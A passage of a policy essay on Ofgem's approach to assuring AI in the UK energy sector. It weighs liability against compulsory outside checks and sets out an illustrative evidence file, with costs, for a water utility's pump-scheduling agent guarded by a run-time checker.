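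A sandbox result does not legally count as an approval. Ofgem states that taking part doesn't mean a system complies with the rules or is suitable for use, and that results will inform but not determine later decisions. Participants will document their methods and results, but Ofgem plans to publish only combined, non-confidential findings. An outsider may therefore learn, for example, that several grid agents had trouble with missing data, but not which ones.

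Two other Ofgem schemes have different purposes. The Energy Regulation Sandbox allows live trials under relaxed rules. In the AI Reg Lab, experts discuss a company's real or hypothetical use of AI. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) reports that participants in July agreed AI should support decisions rather than make them. They were discussing investment decisions, and Ofgem says their views are not its own, so their agreement isn't a ruling against closed-loop control.

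### Ofgem's consultation on AI assurance

Ofgem ran a call for input on AI assurance from 17 June to 12 August 2026. It asked what evidence companies use to show that their AI works as intended, how rigorous checks should be for safety-critical uses, and what role independent audits and certificates should play. In earlier discussions, it had found no shared understanding in the industry of how much evidence is enough, and few methods for monitoring AI in real time.

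The call introduced no new requirements. Ofgem planned to consult formally in early 2027 if the responses made a strong case for guidance. Its consultation, *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*, now seeks views on proposed good-practice guidance. Such guidance could give companies and assessors a common list of evidence, but it probably wouldn't oblige anyone to commission an independent check.

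### Whether new rules are needed

Ofgem (2024) described an initial review of how the energy rules apply to AI. In its later *AI in the energy sector guidance consultation*, the regulator said it considered the existing framework adequate, though its approach might change as AI use expands. The trade association Energy UK (2025) supported this approach and argued that failing to follow Ofgem's AI guidance should not in itself lead to compliance action.

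The best argument for relying on existing rules is that they make operators responsible for the result, whatever tool they use. A company that must pay for its mistakes has a reason to find the best evidence that its agent respects operating limits, and it knows its plant better than any regulator. A rule that prescribed particular tests could become outdated within a year or two. It could also be stricter on a well-tested neural network than on an old script that nobody understands. And if a certificate costs more than the agent saves, a utility may keep using a manual schedule that performs worse.

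Liability may still be too weak an incentive. Suppose an agent saves a network company with a turnover of £40 million about £60,000 a year, but raises the annual chance of a serious failure from 0.1% to 1%. Ofgem's maximum fine, 10% of turnover, would be £4 million. The expected fine rises by at most:

(0.01 − 0.001) × £4 million = £36,000 a year

The agent is still profitable for the company. If the failure would do £50 million of damage to other people, the expected damage rises by £450,000 a year. Lawsuits could make the company bear more of that cost, but it can't pay more than its assets and insurance cover. It may also not know that the risk is 1%, because nobody has required it to measure the risk.

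Supporters of new rules add that compensation cannot undo a death or a contaminated water supply. Evidence is also easiest to get before installation, when the vendor still wants the sale. An agent with a high failure rate can still go a year without an accident, so waiting for violations could leave a bad agent running for a long time.

Opponents of compulsory checks can reply that evidence gathered before installation may be poor, since the 737 MAX was certified before its two fatal crashes. A certificate can also make operators less watchful or give them an excuse in court. Because there are few qualified assessors, a compulsory check could delay useful agents for months. These are good reasons to test the assessors and keep the operator liable after approval, but they don't justify installing an agent with no evidence that it respects its operating limits.

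The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Frontier Economics' *Response to Ofgem's call for input on AI assurance* (2026) opposes a new regime before the evidence warrants one. But the consultancy also says that companies should be able to explain which alternatives they considered for high-impact uses, why they chose the option they did and what evidence would make them intervene. Another consultancy, Oxera, supports an energy-specific framework. Both sell advice to companies that would have to comply. The main disagreement is over whether companies should be required to provide such evidence and whether an outsider should check it.

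The case for a compulsory outside check seems stronger for closed-loop agents that could cause irreversible harm. The operator's duty could be limited to holding a file that an outsider has checked before the agent takes control. The duty should depend on what the software can do to the equipment, so that a dangerous optimiser is covered even if it doesn't count as AI. The operator would remain liable for the outcome.

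### An example file for a pump-scheduling agent

The following file is an illustration, not an existing requirement. An invented water utility serves 150,000 people from eight pumping stations and five tanks. Its control agent, a neural network with frozen weights, decides every 15 minutes which pumps should run. A run-time checker can reject that choice and return to fixed rules, which start a pump when a tank falls to half full and stop it when the tank reaches 90%. The agent doesn't control chlorine.

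| Item in the file | Who produces it | How the verifier checks it | Verifier's days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked limits for tank levels, mains pressure, pump starts and the age of water in tanks | Utility | Compares them with permits, equipment ratings and past incidents | 2 |
| Software versions and input domain | Vendor and utility | Recalculates the hashes on the installed computer; compares the domain with five years of demand | 1 |
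| Hydraulic model of the network | Utility | Compares its predictions with the verifier's own pressure loggers during a planned pump shutdown | 4 |
| Run-time checker's code and a list of command paths | Vendor and utility | Reviews the code, connects an agent built to break the limits, and tries to bypass the checker | 3 |
| Results of hidden emergency tests | Verifier | Has a second engineer repeat a sample | 5 |
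| Fallback test | Utility | Watches night staff switch the agent off | 1 |
| Logs of inputs, proposals and commands | Utility | Compares periods of the verifier's choice with sealed loggers | 1 |
| Plan for changes and drift | Utility and vendor | Agrees the alarm thresholds and which changes need a new check | 1 |

The verifier's work takes 18 days and costs €16,200 at €900 a day. Loggers might add €3,800, which would bring the total to €20,000. The utility's own staff would also need several weeks, mostly to write down the limits and update the hydraulic model.

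For the hidden tests, the verifier could run the utility's model in EPANET, a free simulator from the EPA. The verifier might simulate 300 three-day emergencies, such as a burst main in a heat wave while the largest pump is out for repair. If the agent and checker together break no limit in any of them, the 3/n rule puts their failure rate in such emergencies below about 1%. After a failure, the vendor would have to fix the fault, and the verifier would then test the system on new emergencies.

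Once the agent is running, the utility could send the verifier a short monthly report. Frontier Economics suggests measures for operational systems, including near misses, limit breaches, how often staff override the AI, and whether the fallback works. The verifier could compare the reported breaches with the records from its sealed loggers.

The vendor doesn't need to hand over the agent's weights for this file, because the checker enforces the limits. The file also leaves out months of shadow running, which would add useful evidence but delay the savings. Without the checker, the utility should either obtain much stronger evidence about the agent or keep it in advisory mode.

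The checker and the hidden tests both depend on the hydraulic model, so the hydraulic comparison is worth keeping even though it takes four days, interrupts normal pumping and adds to the utility's costs. If the loggers and tank gauges show that the model overestimates the lowest tank level by up to 0.3 m, the checker has to keep every predicted level at least 0.3 m above the minimum, and the verifier has to rerun the 300 emergencies with that margin.
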